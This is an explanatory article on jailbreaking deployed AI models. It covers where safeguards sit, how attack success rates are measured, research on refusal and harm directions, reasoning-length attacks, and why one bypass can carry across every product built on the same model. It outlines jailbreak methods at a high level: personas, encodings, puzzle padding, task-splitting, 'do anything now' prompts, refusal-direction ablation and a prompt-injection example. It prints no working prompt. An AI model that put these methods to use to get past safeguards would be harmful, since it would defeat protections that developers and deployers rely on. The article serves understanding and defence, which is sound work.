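# Jailbreaking of deployed AI models: how bypasses spread and why they affect every product built on a model

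## What a jailbreak is and where a deployed model's safeguards sit

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce something its safeguards are meant to block. The target is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the input is usually text that anyone can type or paste. The blocked material can range from abuse to a working cyberattack. Safeguards have improved but can still be broken. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that attacks models to test them, had broken every model it tried. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model.

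Jailbreaks matter beyond a single conversation because many firms that sell AI products pay to use a model that another company trained. A bank's help desk, a coding tool and a legal search service may all send their customers' questions to the same model, and a prompt that bypasses the model's safeguards in one product has a fair chance of working in the others.

### How one model reaches its users

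A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a fixed procedure for computing with them. Software splits the input text into fragments called tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, define a language model as a function from input text to a probability distribution over output text.

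The developer, the organisation that trains the model, sets the numbers in stages. Pre-training on enormous amounts of text teaches the model to predict what comes next. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Safety training, which is part of post-training, teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is therefore a learned tendency, stored in the same numbers as everything else the model can do.

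A model is a file, so its developer can run many copies and put different protections around them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company sells one set of weights as two products. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations.

People can reach a model like this in several ways. The developer runs its own apps, such as Claude.ai. It also sells access through a programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send text to the model and receive the answer. Resellers, usually large cloud companies, offer the model on their own platforms; for Claude Fable 5 these are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Some developers publish the model file itself, which anyone can download and run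 on their own machines. Angell and colleagues ran their experiments on 20 of these open-weight models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

The organisation that builds a product on a model is the deployer, and the person typing into the product is the user. Companies use different terms for deployers. OpenAI calls them "developers" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), while Anthropic calls them "operators" in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. A single company can also hold more than one role, as Anthropic does when it builds Claude.ai on its own model. A deployer can also pass models on to its own customers, as the data company Snowflake does with frontier models, according to its customer statement in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

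### The path of a single request

"Safeguards" means all of a model's protections against misuse. Anthropic lists its own as classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. To see where each one sits, suppose an insurer has built a claims assistant on Claude Fable 5, which it accesses through AWS, and a customer types a question.

The insurer's software puts a system prompt in front of that question. This is a set of standing instructions, normally invisible to the customer, about what the assistant is for and what it should decline. The deployer writes it within limits that the developer sets. OpenAI ranks its own instructions first, the deployer's second and the user's last. A small set of hard rules applies to everyone, while deployers and users can change a larger set of defaults. In its published specification, OpenAI (2025) states the general principle that the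 model should follow deployers and users except in categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion".

System prompts offer some protection. Anthropic found that its September 2026 model handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than with no system prompt, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations. A deployer who writes no such instructions probably gets a model somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests than the one in the developer's own app. But a system prompt can only influence the model's answer, not block it, because it is just more text in the model's input.

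A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. The developer trains it and can change it without changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, made new training data and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. Classifiers stop some harmless questions (false positives) and miss some harmful ones (false negatives), and how developers balance these errors affects how quickly they can close a jailbreak.

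This layer still applies if the insurer buys access through a reseller. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS told its customers that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health, and that those answers would be billed at Opus 4.8's price. Only a small group of vetted customers could use the version without these limits.

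Safeguards protect some subjects better than others. The classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. Other subjects tend to get weaker protection. Davies said the institute's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm. He attributed the gap to companies investing in protection against a narrow set of dangers. So a screenshot of a chatbot saying something vile is weak evidence about how well it guards against weapons questions, and vice versa.

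If the classifier lets the customer's message through, the model's safety training, which the developer controls, determines whether the model refuses. Because of how this training works, it can fail when a request takes an unusual form. Classifiers then check the output too, which gives the developer a second chance to catch a request that looked innocent but led to a harmful answer.

The deployer can add its own filters to the model's inputs and outputs. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), which presents a jailbreak benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, lists guard models, filters and human review as measures an organisation can choose after testing a system. The deployer also decides who gets an account and, if the product can take actions, which tools the model can use.

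The last layer detects misuse after it happens. Some misuse is visible only as a pattern across many sessions and accounts, so finding it requires keeping records for a while. Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic with Fable 5, on its own services and on resellers' platforms. To call the model through AWS, our insurer would have had to turn on data sharing, and its data would then leave AWS's security boundary. Many firms in regulated industries disliked this. In response, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would phase in an option for customers to store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems scan the records, and the flags go to the customer's staff. The first person to look at evidence of a new jailbreak may therefore work for a customer, such as a bank, rather than for the developer.

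All of this applies when the developer or a reseller runs the model. A downloaded copy includes the safety training but not the classifiers, access rules or monitoring, which whoever runs the copy would have to rebuild.

### What counts as a jailbreak

People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. A draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which Goel and colleagues quote, defines jailbreaking very broadly, as getting a system to do something "that its developers did not intend for it to do". Anthropic applies the term to behaviours its safeguards aim to prevent, and excludes tricks that reveal Claude's system prompt, since it publishes those prompts. The difference has practical effects. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its release, and that Anthropic replied that this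 was no real jailbreak.

A harder case comes from red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, either with its owner's permission or for research. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that in ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that its policy allows individually. Four of those ten sessions produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), each time with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. Whether that counts as a jailbreak of Fable 5.1 depends on whether the safeguards are meant to block single answers or finished attacks. Anthropic's definition of robustness includes resistance to automated pipelines of several models, so the company can't dismiss the question entirely.

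When testers find a flaw that affects several companies, the careful course is coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately to all affected parties and publish it after an agreed time for repair.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests on a model. Davies describes it as a recipe that keeps yielding accurate harmful information through a process that needs many exchanges with the model, rather than producing a single toxic remark.

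"Universal" describes the range of requests a jailbreak works on. "Transfer" means that a jailbreak made for one model also works on a different model. Neither property implies the other, so a universal jailbreak for one company's model may fail on every rival model.

### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report a jailbreak's effectiveness as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers when the jailbreak is used. This rate depends heavily on how many tries each request gets. Suppose three jailbreaks are tested on the same 100 harmful requests, and a request counts as answered if at least one try works.

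| Jailbreak | 1 try per request | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: every request works one time in ten | 10% | 65% | over 99% |
| B: ten requests always work, ninety never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| C: every request works every time | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for A are averages. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is about 0.65 when p is 0.1 and K is 10. With one try per request, A and B have the same success rate, but with enough tries A succeeds on nearly every request, while B never succeeds on more than ten. With fifty tries per request, A's success rate is almost the same as C's. However, an attacker using A fails nine times on average for each success, and classifiers and monitoring can detect those failed attempts.

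Angell and colleagues deal with this by reporting two numbers. They generate ten answers to each prompt and have another AI model, the judge, score every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). The average score is the jailbreak's strength and the highest score is its success. If one answer is fully harmful and the other nine score zero, strength is 0.1 and success is 1.0. If all ten are fully harmful, both numbers are 1.0.

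Published comparisons have gone wrong on this point. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study by Huang and colleagues. That study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, based on the best of 392 answers per request, and 31% for a rival, based on a single answer. A request that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 160 requests with no jailbreak and sampled 50 answers to each. They got at least one "success" on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, with a somewhat different judge.

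Errors by the judge can also distort a success rate. In a worked example from the same paper, jailbreaks succeed half the time against each of two systems. A judge that grades 80% of each system's answers correctly still puts the success rates at 60% and 46%, because it errs in different directions on the two systems. Some test sets also contain requests that are hardly harmful, such as one for tips on adult dating apps. A success rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of tries, the judge and the list of requests.

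### Prompt injection, fine-tuning and theft

Prompt injection is the problem people most often confuse with jailbreaking. Goel and colleagues, following the draft standard, treat a jailbreak as a prompt injection in which the user writes the offending instructions. It seems clearer to keep the terms apart, because the user attacks the safeguards in a jailbreak but is normally the victim of a prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. A hidden line might tell an email assistant to forward the user's messages to a stranger. Training a model to refuse dangerous subjects does little against this, because forwarding mail is an ordinary task. Anthropic tests resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injections separately.

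Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, which changes its parameters. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can fine-tune it to remove its refusals, and then no longer needs a clever prompt. This changes only their own copy. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude attacks through weights or fine-tuning from their framework because measuring them requires a different set-up. Davies saw much less progress in defending models whose weights an attacker can edit.

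Stealing accounts or data is also different from jailbreaking. Anthropic reports that some attempted misuse involved credentials stolen or misappropriated from business customers. A thief who logs in as a customer faces the same safeguards as that customer and may still need a jailbreak to get past them. The exception is a login from a vetted organisation with access to a model like Mythos 5.1, for which some safeguards are already off.

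## How a prompt overrides safety training

Safety training adjusts a model's parameters so that the words that open a refusal are by far the most likely to follow a harmful request. Apart from classifiers, which sit outside the model, no code checks the request against a list of forbidden subjects and blocks the answer, so a jailbreak only has to change the input enough to make other words more likely.

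Strong models lose little of their ability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on five benchmarks under 28 jailbreaks. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%. Safety training seems to leave a model's abilities mostly intact and add a tendency to refuse.

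### Two causes proposed in 2023

Later papers still start from two causes that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken*, when GPT-4 was new.

The first kind of failure is called competing objectives. Training pushes a model towards several goals at once, including following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can set these against each other. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained an assistant to add "check with your doctor" to every medical answer and to respect any length limit the user sets. If a user asks for a one-word reply on whether toddlers need more sleep than adults, the assistant can't do both, so it follows whichever goal has the stronger influence on that input. Jailbreaks of this kind set other goals against refusal, for instance by imposing style rules that leave no room to refuse. Once a model has begun to comply,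 its pre-training also makes it more likely to continue, because writers of ordinary text seldom break off to refuse.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can handle kinds of input it was never trained to refuse. For example, a developer might use thousands of English examples to train a recipe assistant never to suggest peanuts. If the assistant can also handle Welsh because its pre-training text included some, it might well answer a Welsh request with a recipe for peanut sauce.

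Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. With no jailbreak, GPT-4 answered one of them and Claude v1.3 answered none. With the best combination of techniques, GPT-4 answered 94% and Claude answered 81%. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model, though that gives the attacker 28 tries per request.

Their controls provide more evidence about the causes. GPT-4 answered eight of 32 requests when the prompt included rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and none when those rules were reversed to invite apologies. Requests written in a standard text encoding provided evidence for the second cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read them, so the attack didn't work on it, while GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic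 had trained it against them, but other kinds of attack still worked.

They argued from this that larger models alone would not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from the training goal itself, which typically penalises a model for drifting too far from its pre-trained state, and a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to cover. But they could test these closed models only from the outside, and they presented both causes as hypotheses. The causes also overlap, since a request for an odd format can be unfamiliar to safety training and also be an instruction to obey. Almost any successful jailbreak could probably be attributed to one cause or the other afterwards, so studies of the model's internals are a useful check.

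### Harm and refusal as directions

For each token it processes, a model computes a list of a few thousand numbers, which each layer of the network updates in turn. This list is the model's internal representation of the text up to that point. Researchers treat it as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space that correspond to a concept such as harm.

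Researchers usually find the direction by running the model on a few hundred harmful and a few hundred harmless requests, averaging the lists of numbers for each group, subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one and scaling the result to length 1. If *h* is the list for a new request and *v* is the direction, the strength of the signal is the dot product *h·v*. In a toy model with two numbers per list, harmful requests might average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), which scales to the direction (1, 0). A harmful request at (4.5, 7) has a signal of 4.5. If a jailbreak moves the same request to (1.5, 9), the signal drops to 1.5, close to the harmless average of 1.

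Anyone who has the model file can also edit these numbers while the model runs. Researchers found in 2024 that deleting one direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it produced refusals of harmless ones, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. Zhao, Fu and colleagues repeated this on the open-weight model Qwen3-14B in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025). Deleting the direction raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut the share of harmless requests it answered from 94% to 1%.

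A single direction does not fully describe refusal, though. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. Typical pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet pushing the model along any of these directions had almost the same effect of making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

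A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, which matters for understanding jailbreaks. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal representations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the request. At the first point, the representations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the second, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The team then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Shifting a harmless request's representation along the direction associated with harmfulness changed the model's reply from no to yes, while shifting it along the refusal direction generally left the reply at no.

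So a jailbreak could in principle weaken either signal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B for three classes of jailbreak and found three different patterns.

| Class of jailbreak | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model plays a persona | present | suppressed | strong |
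| Another model rewords the request | suppressed | present | strong |
| The request is disguised as computer code | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

In all three cases, the harm signal is present while the model writes the harmful text. With the persona and the rewording, the refusal signal is also strong by then, but Chua and colleagues think it comes too late, because the prompt has already committed the model to complying. They then trained the model to make the two signals rise together, before and during the answer, which cut the average attack success rate by more than three quarters. This result fits their explanation, but the training also included ordinary practice in refusing, which may account for some of the improvement.

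### Whether unlike jailbreaks share a mechanism

Three attacks showed three different patterns, which suggests that jailbreaks work in different ways. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL, found more similarity in how jailbreaks work, using more jailbreaks and older models. It covers 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven open-weight models from 2023 and 2024.

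For each type of jailbreak that worked, the researchers compared the model's internal representations of the same requests with and without the jailbreak, then averaged the differences. This average, called a jailbreak vector, represents how that type of jailbreak shifts the model. In the four more vulnerable models, the vectors for different types pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66.

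In the stronger test, the researchers subtracted one jailbreak type's vector while the model responded to another type. They used only attacks that had worked before, so the success rate started at 100%. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same size. They also tried the jailbreak vectors with the harm direction removed, to see how much of the effect depended on that direction.

| Model | Success left after subtracting jailbreak vectors | The same vectors without the harm direction | Random vectors |
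|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

Random interference alone breaks between 29% and 43% of the attacks, so the jailbreak vectors should be compared with the last column, and they still do far better. Even the vector from a jailbreak made of gibberish characters worked against jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences. This is good evidence that these jailbreaks have something in common. In three of the models, a large part of what they share is a weaker harm signal, but in MPT 7B it is almost entirely something else, which the study doesn't identify.

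But the sample leans towards one kind of attack. Ball and colleagues took most of their jailbreaks from Wei and colleagues but left out the two text encodings, which are among the clearest cases of mismatched generalisation. The three better-defended Llama models gave similar results, but with at most 50 successful attacks on each.

In *JailbreakScope*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, He, Wang and colleagues tested seven jailbreak strategies on five Llama and Vicuna models. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal representations, to tell harmful prompts from safe ones. In Llama 2 7B, the probes were about 99% accurate from roughly the tenth layer on. The probes classified most jailbreaks as safe in the early layers. At the last layer, they still classified some strategies as safe but classified others as harmful.

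They also traced refusals to a few components. In Llama 2 7B, one attention head (a part that carries information between tokens) pushed the output most strongly towards words such as "sorry", and another pushed it towards agreement. Across the five models, strategies that shifted such components more also tended to score as safer on the probes. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.79, which means one measure accounts for roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in the other.

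He and colleagues conclude that all seven strategies suppress the refusal component and strengthen the agreement component. Their measurements support the claim about agreement better than the claim about refusal. In eight of the 35 combinations of model and strategy, the refusal component stayed within 2% of its level for a plain harmful request. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the gibberish jailbreak left the refusal component essentially unchanged and raised the agreement component from about zero to nearly its level for a safe request. That looks more like competing objectives, where the push towards helping outweighs a refusal signal that is still there.

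### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Writing in *Fortune* in November, Nolan (2025) reported that jailbreaks succeeded more often when models reasoned for longer, although more steps might be expected to help a model catch a harmful request. The success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 51% at natural length and 80% or more with extended reasoning. The weakness reportedly affects nearly every major model.

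*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* describes a pilot on a single open-weight model, s1-32B, with 100 harmful requests. The model complied with 27% of the requests when Zhao, Fu and colleagues cut its reasoning short, 51% when they left it alone and 80% when they prompted the model to extend it. They then built a jailbreak that puts a long, harmless puzzle before the harmful request. It succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests against four commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Those rates provide little evidence about the effect of reasoning length, because an attacking model kept revising each prompt in response to the target's replies.

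The closest thing to a test of reasoning length on a commercial model was a run on GPT-5-mini, with 50 requests at each of three reasoning-effort settings. The jailbreak succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. Success did not rise steadily with effort, and the largest gap was only four requests. The pilot's pattern therefore did not reappear, although effort settings may not control reasoning length exactly, as the paper points out.

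The researchers think the puzzle dilutes the refusal signal. In Qwen3-14B, the signal weakened as they lengthened the puzzle reasoning from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, and the model's attention shifted from the harmful request to the puzzle. A smaller test on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B showed the same trend.

Results from 2026 are mixed on whether more reasoning makes models safer. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that attacks on three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 succeeded less often as the reasoning got shorter, and least often with reasoning switched off. But *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested harmful requests hidden in pieces across long documents, and found that the share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4%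 at high.

The content of the reasoning probably matters more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) measured how much of each chain of thought dealt with safety, and found a clearly higher share in refusals than in successful jailbreaks. The share shrank as attacks grew more complex. A puzzle adds reasoning about the puzzle, and a request split into scattered pieces takes some reasoning before its harm is visible. The link between safety reasoning and refusal is only a correlation, but Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, did find that the chain of thought influences the outcome. When they fixed its text in four open models, whether the model refused varied much less from run to run.

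This evidence does not establish how the strongest models of late 2026 behave. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) still lists the interaction between jailbreaks and reasoning as an open question.

### Jailbreaks that leave the harm signal in place

Ball and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that best hid harm from the model were not the most successful, which suggests that jailbreaks don't work mainly by hiding harm. Asking for the answer as a poem reduced the harm signal more than almost any other technique, yet succeeded on only 30% to 63% of requests, depending on the model. One persona jailbreak barely reduced the signal in Qwen1.5 14B and succeeded about 96% of the time. Similarly, He and colleagues found successful attacks whose internal representation stayed close to that of plainly harmful requests. In some of these, the model began with a refusal and then supplied the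 material.

Ball and colleagues suggest two explanations, both taken from 2023 work. The harm signal may be present but fail to trigger a refusal on an unfamiliar kind of input, or the model's tendency to follow the instructions may be stronger than that signal. Neither easily explains what Chua and colleagues found with reworded requests, where the model complied even though the refusal signal itself was present before it answered.

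The measurements may also be flawed. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that different kinds of harm do not share a single direction, and that a direction can pick up wording instead of meaning. A "weaker harm signal" might therefore partly reflect different wording in the prompt. He et al. add that a probe can detect harm in a representation even if the model doesn't use that information when it refuses.

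These studies also needed access to model weights, so they cover open models, mostly small ones, and outsiders can't repeat them on closed models such as Claude. Ball and colleagues and He and colleagues studied only single-message attacks. The universal jailbreaks that Davies described take many exchanges, and no one yet knows how the harm and refusal signals change over a conversation that long.

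## Why one jailbreak reaches every product built on a model, and how that differs from a breach at one firm

Two firms that build on the same model run the same parameters, so their products share the same learned tendency to refuse, with the same gaps, which neither firm can fix. This is the main reason a jailbreak found in one product often works in another. Whether it works in every product depends on the safeguards that the developer and each firm have put around the model.

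### From one prompt to many products

The system prompt and the user's message reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for trusted instructions, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains. If θ is the model's parameters, *s* a product's system prompt and *x* the jailbreak, the chance that the model complies is P_θ(comply | *s* followed by *x*). Using the same jailbreak on another product built on the model changes only *s*, so the jailbreak still works unless the new *s* makes a refusal much more likely.

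The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because a chat box accepts text from anyone with an account. The attacker can also develop the prompt on a cheaper product or a private copy of the model, then paste it into the target once it works. The target's logs then contain the successful message but none of the failed attempts.

Suppose a developer sells access to its model and also publishes the model file. A bank has built a customer assistant on the model, a software firm has built a coding tool on it, and a student runs a downloaded copy on a laptop. The student finds a phrasing that gets the model to write malware. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) counts an attack as successful only if the prompt passes the input filter, the model produces the harmful answer, and the answer passes the output filter. The chance of success is therefore the product of three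 probabilities, each of which assumes that the attack got through the earlier stages.

| Product | Request passes input filters | Model complies | Answer passes output filters | Success per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's assistant | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Coding tool | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| Downloaded copy | no filter | 90% | no filter | 90% |

The bank has told its assistant to discuss only banking and has added its own filters to the developer's classifiers. The coding tool uses only the developer's classifiers, and its instructions encourage the model to write code. The laptop has no classifiers or instructions.

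The same prompt threatens all three products, but its chance of success differs widely among them. Repeated tries narrow the gap, since ten independent tries at the bank have about the same chance of at least one success as a single try at the coding tool. Real tries would not be fully independent, because a classifier usually gives the same result for the same text, so the attacker would have to keep rewording the request.

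The value of the bank's extra protection depends on what the attacker wants. Malware from the bank's assistant is no more useful than malware from the laptop, so someone who only wants the text will use the weakest product. In that case, the bank's filters save it some embarrassment but probably prevent little harm to anyone else. Someone who wants to see another customer's account has to go through the bank, so its protections matter a great deal.

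### One model behind different instructions and filters

The largest test of many products built on one developer's models used custom GPTs, which are small apps that people build on OpenAI's models by adding instructions, files and tools. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) sent the same fixed prompts to thousands of these apps. One role-play prompt, which asked for instructions for making explosives, worked on 96.51% of them. The stated sample is 14,904 apps, but the counts by category add up to 4,648, apparently because the team tested only 200 apps from each of the two miscellaneous categories. Even with the smaller sample, the prompt would have worked on about 4,500 apps.

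A different prompt, based on the well-known "do anything now" persona, worked on only 6% of apps overall by the same counts, and on between 2% and 19% depending on the category. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had already trained its models to resist this widely circulated persona. If so, the fix spread through the shared model, just as the weakness had, and nearly all of the apps benefited without their creators doing anything.

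An app's purpose also affected how well a jailbreak worked. A character-play prompt that asked for malicious code worked on 39% of the image-generation apps and 88% of the programming apps. OpenAI's own models were generally safer than the custom GPTs but shared several of their weaknesses, so Ogundoyin and colleagues concluded that apps can inherit a weakness from the model or make it worse.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, isolated the effect of instructions more cleanly by testing one small open-weight model, Google's gemma-3-4b-it, with 100 different system prompts and changing nothing else. Across about 2,600 test prompts, the attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. Some of that spread may come from the scoring, because one of the study's two judges counts almost any reply without a stock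 refusal phrase as a success, so an assistant that changes the subject would look jailbroken. The figures are also averages over many attacks, so they don't show how often an attack that worked under one system prompt also worked under another.

The same study tested a simple defence of putting an example of an attack and a refusal before each prompt. An example chosen for one configuration beat randomly drawn examples on 91% of the other configurations. But this kind of defence also makes models less helpful. In the part of the study that covered many models, it cut the share of harmless requests they answered from 73% to 41% by one judge's count, and on new attacks the gain in safety was about as large as the loss in helpfulness.

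A deployer's instructions may also become less effective as a conversation gets longer. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that a system prompt defended well against four fixed jailbreaks when the whole input was short. The paper suggests that the instructions may have worked because they sat close to the attack, and it cites earlier findings that models attend less to the system prompt over long dialogues. A bank that tests its assistant only with short exchanges could therefore overestimate its protection.

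Filters can make a bigger difference than instructions, but the choice of filter matters as much as having one. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) ran the same attacks on two models, with and without various input filters. The table gives single-try success rates for one of them. The DSN attack adds a string of machine-optimised characters to the request, and ReNeLLM rewrites the request and places it inside another task.

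| Input filter | DSN | The attack labelled "Adaptive" | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 83% | 60% |
| PPL, which flags improbable text | 1% | 83% | 64% |
| PG, a classifier | 36% | 0% | 63% |
| WG, another classifier | 2% | 0% | 25% |

Suppose one firm puts the PPL filter in front of this model and a second firm uses PG. DSN would almost never work at the first firm but would work about a third of the time at the second. The Adaptive attack would work most of the time at the first and never at the second. ReNeLLM would get through at both. Even WG, the best filter in the table, gave much less protection against repeated attempts. ReNeLLM's success rate against it rose from 25% to 60% when the attack could use all its permitted queries. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* found the same weakness in four other defences,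 where attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points once the attacker could try again.

None of these studies compared one model across cloud platforms, but the platforms differ. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen access to its AI services, describes the protections that Microsoft added to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Classifiers checked prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, at four levels of severity. A detector for jailbreak attempts was optional. Customers could adjust the filters separately for prompts and answers, although only approved customers had full control. Two firms could therefore buy the same OpenAI model on Azure and have different protection, and the protection would differ again for a firm that bought the model directly from OpenAI.

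A jailbreak does not necessarily work on every product built on a model. All of them share the weakness in the model's parameters, but an attacker can exploit it only where the safeguards around the model let both the request and the answer through.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same frontier model with different classifiers around it. The same is true of their 5.1 successors. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the switch to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 and Mythos 5 performed effectively the same. It also planned a third version for vetted biology researchers.

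| Version | Cybersecurity classifiers | Biology and chemistry classifiers | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | on | on | the public |
| Mythos 5 for cyberdefenders | lifted | on | vetted organisations |
| Planned biology version | on | lifted | selected researchers |

If someone finds wording that the cybersecurity classifiers miss, the bypass affects Fable 5 on every platform that sells it, and it would also affect the biology version. It does not affect the cyberdefenders, who have no such classifiers to get past. The model itself may still refuse the request, because the wording gets past only the classifiers.

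Now suppose the wording overrides the model's safety training but the classifiers would still flag the request as an attack. A vetted user of Mythos 5, where the classifiers are lifted, would get the answer, while a Fable 5 user would get a reply from Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In both cases the jailbreak has worked on the parameters the two products share. Mythos 5 is more exposed, but it has fewer users and Anthropic has vetted them, which is presumably why Anthropic was willing to lift the classifiers there.

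When Amazon researchers reported a bypass of Fable 5 that June, Anthropic trained a better classifier, and its account mentions no change to the underlying model. This fix protects only the products that run the classifier. If the model still tends to comply with such requests, any version that Anthropic later sold without the classifier would have the same weakness.

### What a deployer can limit

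A deployer can't retrain a closed model, but it decides what a successful jailbreak can reach. A bank's customer records aren't in the model's parameters unless someone trained the model on them. They become reachable when the bank connects its database to the assistant, and the bank chooses how to do that.

Suppose a bank's assistant can look up any account number it puts in a query. A jailbroken assistant might then look up a stranger's account. The bank can prevent this by having its own software check who has logged in and return only that person's records. The check is ordinary code outside the model, so no prompt can override it. Spending limits and a human approval step before a payment protect the bank in the same way. Similarly, a coding tool can run commands inside a sealed environment with no access to passwords or the live product.

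These limits matter more as products gain abilities. *From Models to Services* (2026) observes that when models use tools, the harm grows from wrong text to wrong actions. For example, an assistant that can issue refunds can lose its owner money, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions can embarrass its owner.

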